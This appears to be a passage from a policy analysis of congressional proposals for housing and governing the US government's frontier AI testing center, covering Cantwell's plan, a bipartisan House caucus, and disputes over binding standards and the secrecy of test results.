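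Readers disagree about whether companies would have to follow the standards in Senator Cantwell's plan. *Sen. Cantwell Unveils Six-Point Plan to Govern Frontier AI* (Krishnan, 2026) describes them as enforceable, while Cato hopes that NIST's involvement would keep them voluntary. Cato also notes that the plan's introduction calls for an independent audit before release, but the section on audits does not clearly require one. Only a bill can settle the question. Binding standards would change NIST's relationship with developers, who now deal with it partly because it does not write rules for them.

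Six days later, Cantwell and Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, sent a letter asking the White House to give the center the budget and expertise to keep up with frontier models, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*. They wanted both the center and Energy's laboratories to be able to test models independently for serious national security risks. Cantwell would therefore keep the center in NIST and have Energy test alongside it. Like Obernolte, she has an institutional stake, as the senior Democrat on the Senate committee that oversees NIST.

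The House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which began on 19 November, has proposed nothing specific for the center. Its launch announcement, *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus Focused on AI* (Office of Rep. George Whitesides, 2026), does not mention the center or NIST. The caucus plans to develop and endorse bills, brief members after AI incidents, and help congressional offices find experts. It has 29 members, including its three co-chairs, and eight of the 29 are Republicans. According to Wheatley's *Lawmakers form bipartisan caucus to create meaningful AI safety legislation* (2026), Whitesides wants the caucus to be a "conduit" for bringing refined legislation to the House floor.

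Obernolte, Trahan and Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, have all joined the caucus, so it could easily endorse a codification bill. Obernolte and Trahan had also signed a September letter urging House leaders to take up AI oversight bills immediately. FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* quotes their complaint that Congress "cannot rely on what are clearly risky testing protocols" at AI companies. That is a good argument for government testers, but not for housing them in any particular agency.

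### Disagreements that evidence could settle, and one it could not

Some of these disputes are about facts, and Congress could find out more before it chooses a host:

- Would developers lend unreleased models to Energy or a new agency? Committees could ask them under oath, and could examine the agreements that already let other agencies' testers take part.
- Has Commerce's growth mission ever changed a finding? The department's comments on draft evaluations would be the best evidence, if committees could get them.
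- Would a statute help the center recruit? Former staff and people who turned down jobs there could say whether its uncertain future influenced them.

Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same answers. Suppose the center finds that a new American model gives a novice real help in making a pathogen, and the developer is about to sign a large contract abroad. Someone with Kratsios's January priorities might want the center to turn its test into a standard that every company can use. Someone most concerned with competitiveness might prefer a private warning, so the company can fix the model before its customers hear about the problem. A safety advocate would want proof of the fix, and might want the public to know about the danger even if the company lost the contract.

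The administration has already decided that, under its voluntary framework for testing advanced models, neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results or even disclose which companies took part, according to CBS News. Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, objected that the public has a right to know how the government interprets the law. Officials could reply that secrecy keeps dangerous details from criminals and makes developers more willing to cooperate. Testers at the Energy Department would face the same choice as testers at NIST about whether the public, the developer or the president should hear the results first, and technical skill would not settle it.
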